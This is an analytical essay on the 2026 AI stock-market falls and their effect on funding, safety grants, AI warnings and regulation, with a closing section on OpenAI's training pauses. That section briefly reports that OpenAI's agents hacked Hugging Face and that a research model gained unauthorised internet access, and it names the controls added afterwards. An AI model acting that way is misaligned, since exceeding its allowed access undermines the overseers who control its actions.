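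The falls did make it more expensive for weaker companies to raise money. SpaceX had to offer a yield of 8.3% on its $32 billion debt sale, or about $2.7 billion a year in interest. One analyst took this as a sign that lenders would soon turn away riskier borrowers such as CoreWeave. Mathis (2026) reported in *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* that the Australian data center company Firmus abandoned a planned stock offering in October. OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion. In China, one investment manager expected the crash to stop many companies from listing their shares.

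Anthropic, on the other hand, sold the largest stock offering in history the day before the S&P 500 entered its correction. Investors had become choosier, but a developer with fast-growing revenue could still raise more money than ever. If this continues, tighter funding will first change which developers have the most compute, and will slow the whole industry only later, if at all.

### Safety money

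The year's falls are little evidence for or against the argument that a bust would deprive safety work of funding. Shareholders in Korean and Chinese companies lost the most, while the largest safety donors hold American shares. Anthropic's stock, which could fund much of the next wave of donations, was still well above its offer price on December 4.

A small effect would not show up in yearly totals. Coefficient Giving could have made most of its 2026 commitments before November, and multi-year grants would delay any cuts until 2027 or later. Any cuts to companies' safety teams because of the correction would probably also come in next year's budgets. There is not yet good evidence on whether the falls reduced safety grants or teams.

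### Warnings and new rules

The market falls have partly tested the argument that a crash would discredit warnings about AI, and the evidence is mostly against it. In November, analysts argued about profits and prices. David Trainer, who runs the research firm New Constructs, said that "the bubble is popping", but he was criticizing excessive investment. Karan Ramchandani, an investor whom ABC News also quoted, said "AI isn't going away". Neither said that falling prices made AI less dangerous.

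Pierre Yared, the acting head of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, was the only prominent official to reject an AI warning during these episodes. In February he called the Citrini story "science fiction", according to Claims Journal (2026) and PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*. But he was rejecting a forecast of mass unemployment, and trying to calm a market that had taken it seriously. In August 2025, by contrast, White House officials dismissed fears of imminent AGI after the launch of GPT-5, although no crash had occurred. In this small sample, a disappointing product has done more to discredit warnings than a fall in share prices. A longer bust with weak products could discredit them in both ways at once.

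The effect on regulation is harder to see, partly because politics helped to cause the November fall. Democrats had won seats in Congress after promising to crack down on the industry. Texas and Georgia, both of which offer incentives for data centers, elected Democratic governors who had promised to stop new construction. Investors sold AI shares because they expected tougher rules, so the fall isn't evidence that a crash leads to such rules. The governors were also responding to a backlash against data centers, not to fears of misaligned AI. But if they keep their promise, they may slow the growth of compute more than any of the year's price falls has.

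None of the falls has yet led Congress to pass a safety law. There is also little reason to think they blocked one, because the House committee's chairman had already said in September that he expected no vote on AI before 2027. Governments that responded to falling shares tried to repair the market. China's chief market regulator met investors in October to discuss how to improve the capital markets, and Korean investors were hoping in December that the authorities would use an expanded fund to support share prices. After earlier crashes, too, lawmakers mostly addressed the financial problem.

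The White House did not seem afraid of hurting AI shares. On November 20, with prices already plunging, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad. He may have wanted to keep the construction, and its contribution to growth, in the United States, but the timing suggests that the stock market was not his first concern.

### OpenAI's training pauses

The clearest interruptions to AI work in 2026 had nothing to do with falling share prices. On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from its other customers in time, so it took two models, Mythos and Fable 5, offline for almost everyone, according to *The AI bubble, the bills, and the bans* (Constantin, 2026). The shutdown interrupted the use of these models, but not necessarily the training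 of new ones.

OpenAI itself paused some of its training twice. On August 18, about a month after its agents hacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

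The September pause would have been a poor way for OpenAI to save money, though some critics suspected that talk of slowing down was an excuse to do so. OpenAI expected to spend about $80 billion in 2026, or roughly $220 million a day. Avoiding all spending during the 11-day pause would have saved it $2.4 billion, about 5% of the cash it expected to burn that year. The real saving must have been far smaller, since OpenAI still had to pay its staff, serve its customers and meet its computing contracts. Money was not especially scarce at the time either, as the S&P 500 reached its record five days after the pause ended.

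A pause for safety and a shortage of money would also affect different work. OpenAI stopped its most capable models first because those were the ones it was worried about. A developer short of money would want to protect its best models to keep customers, and would more likely cut long-term experiments or give up future data centers. OpenAI kept its chips and researchers during the pause, so it could restart once it had dealt with the problem. It now runs frontier training without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A developer that stopped training because it couldn't pay its rent would have no particular reason to add such controls, and might have laid off the people who could build them.

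The pauses were too short to delay AI by much. They lasted about 25 days in total, and the first covered only some of OpenAI's training. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow by about 17% in 25 days, so OpenAI could have lost roughly that much growth at most, while its rivals kept working. A bust could cause a much longer delay across many companies, but it would begin when the money ran out, whether or not anyone had just seen a model do something dangerous.
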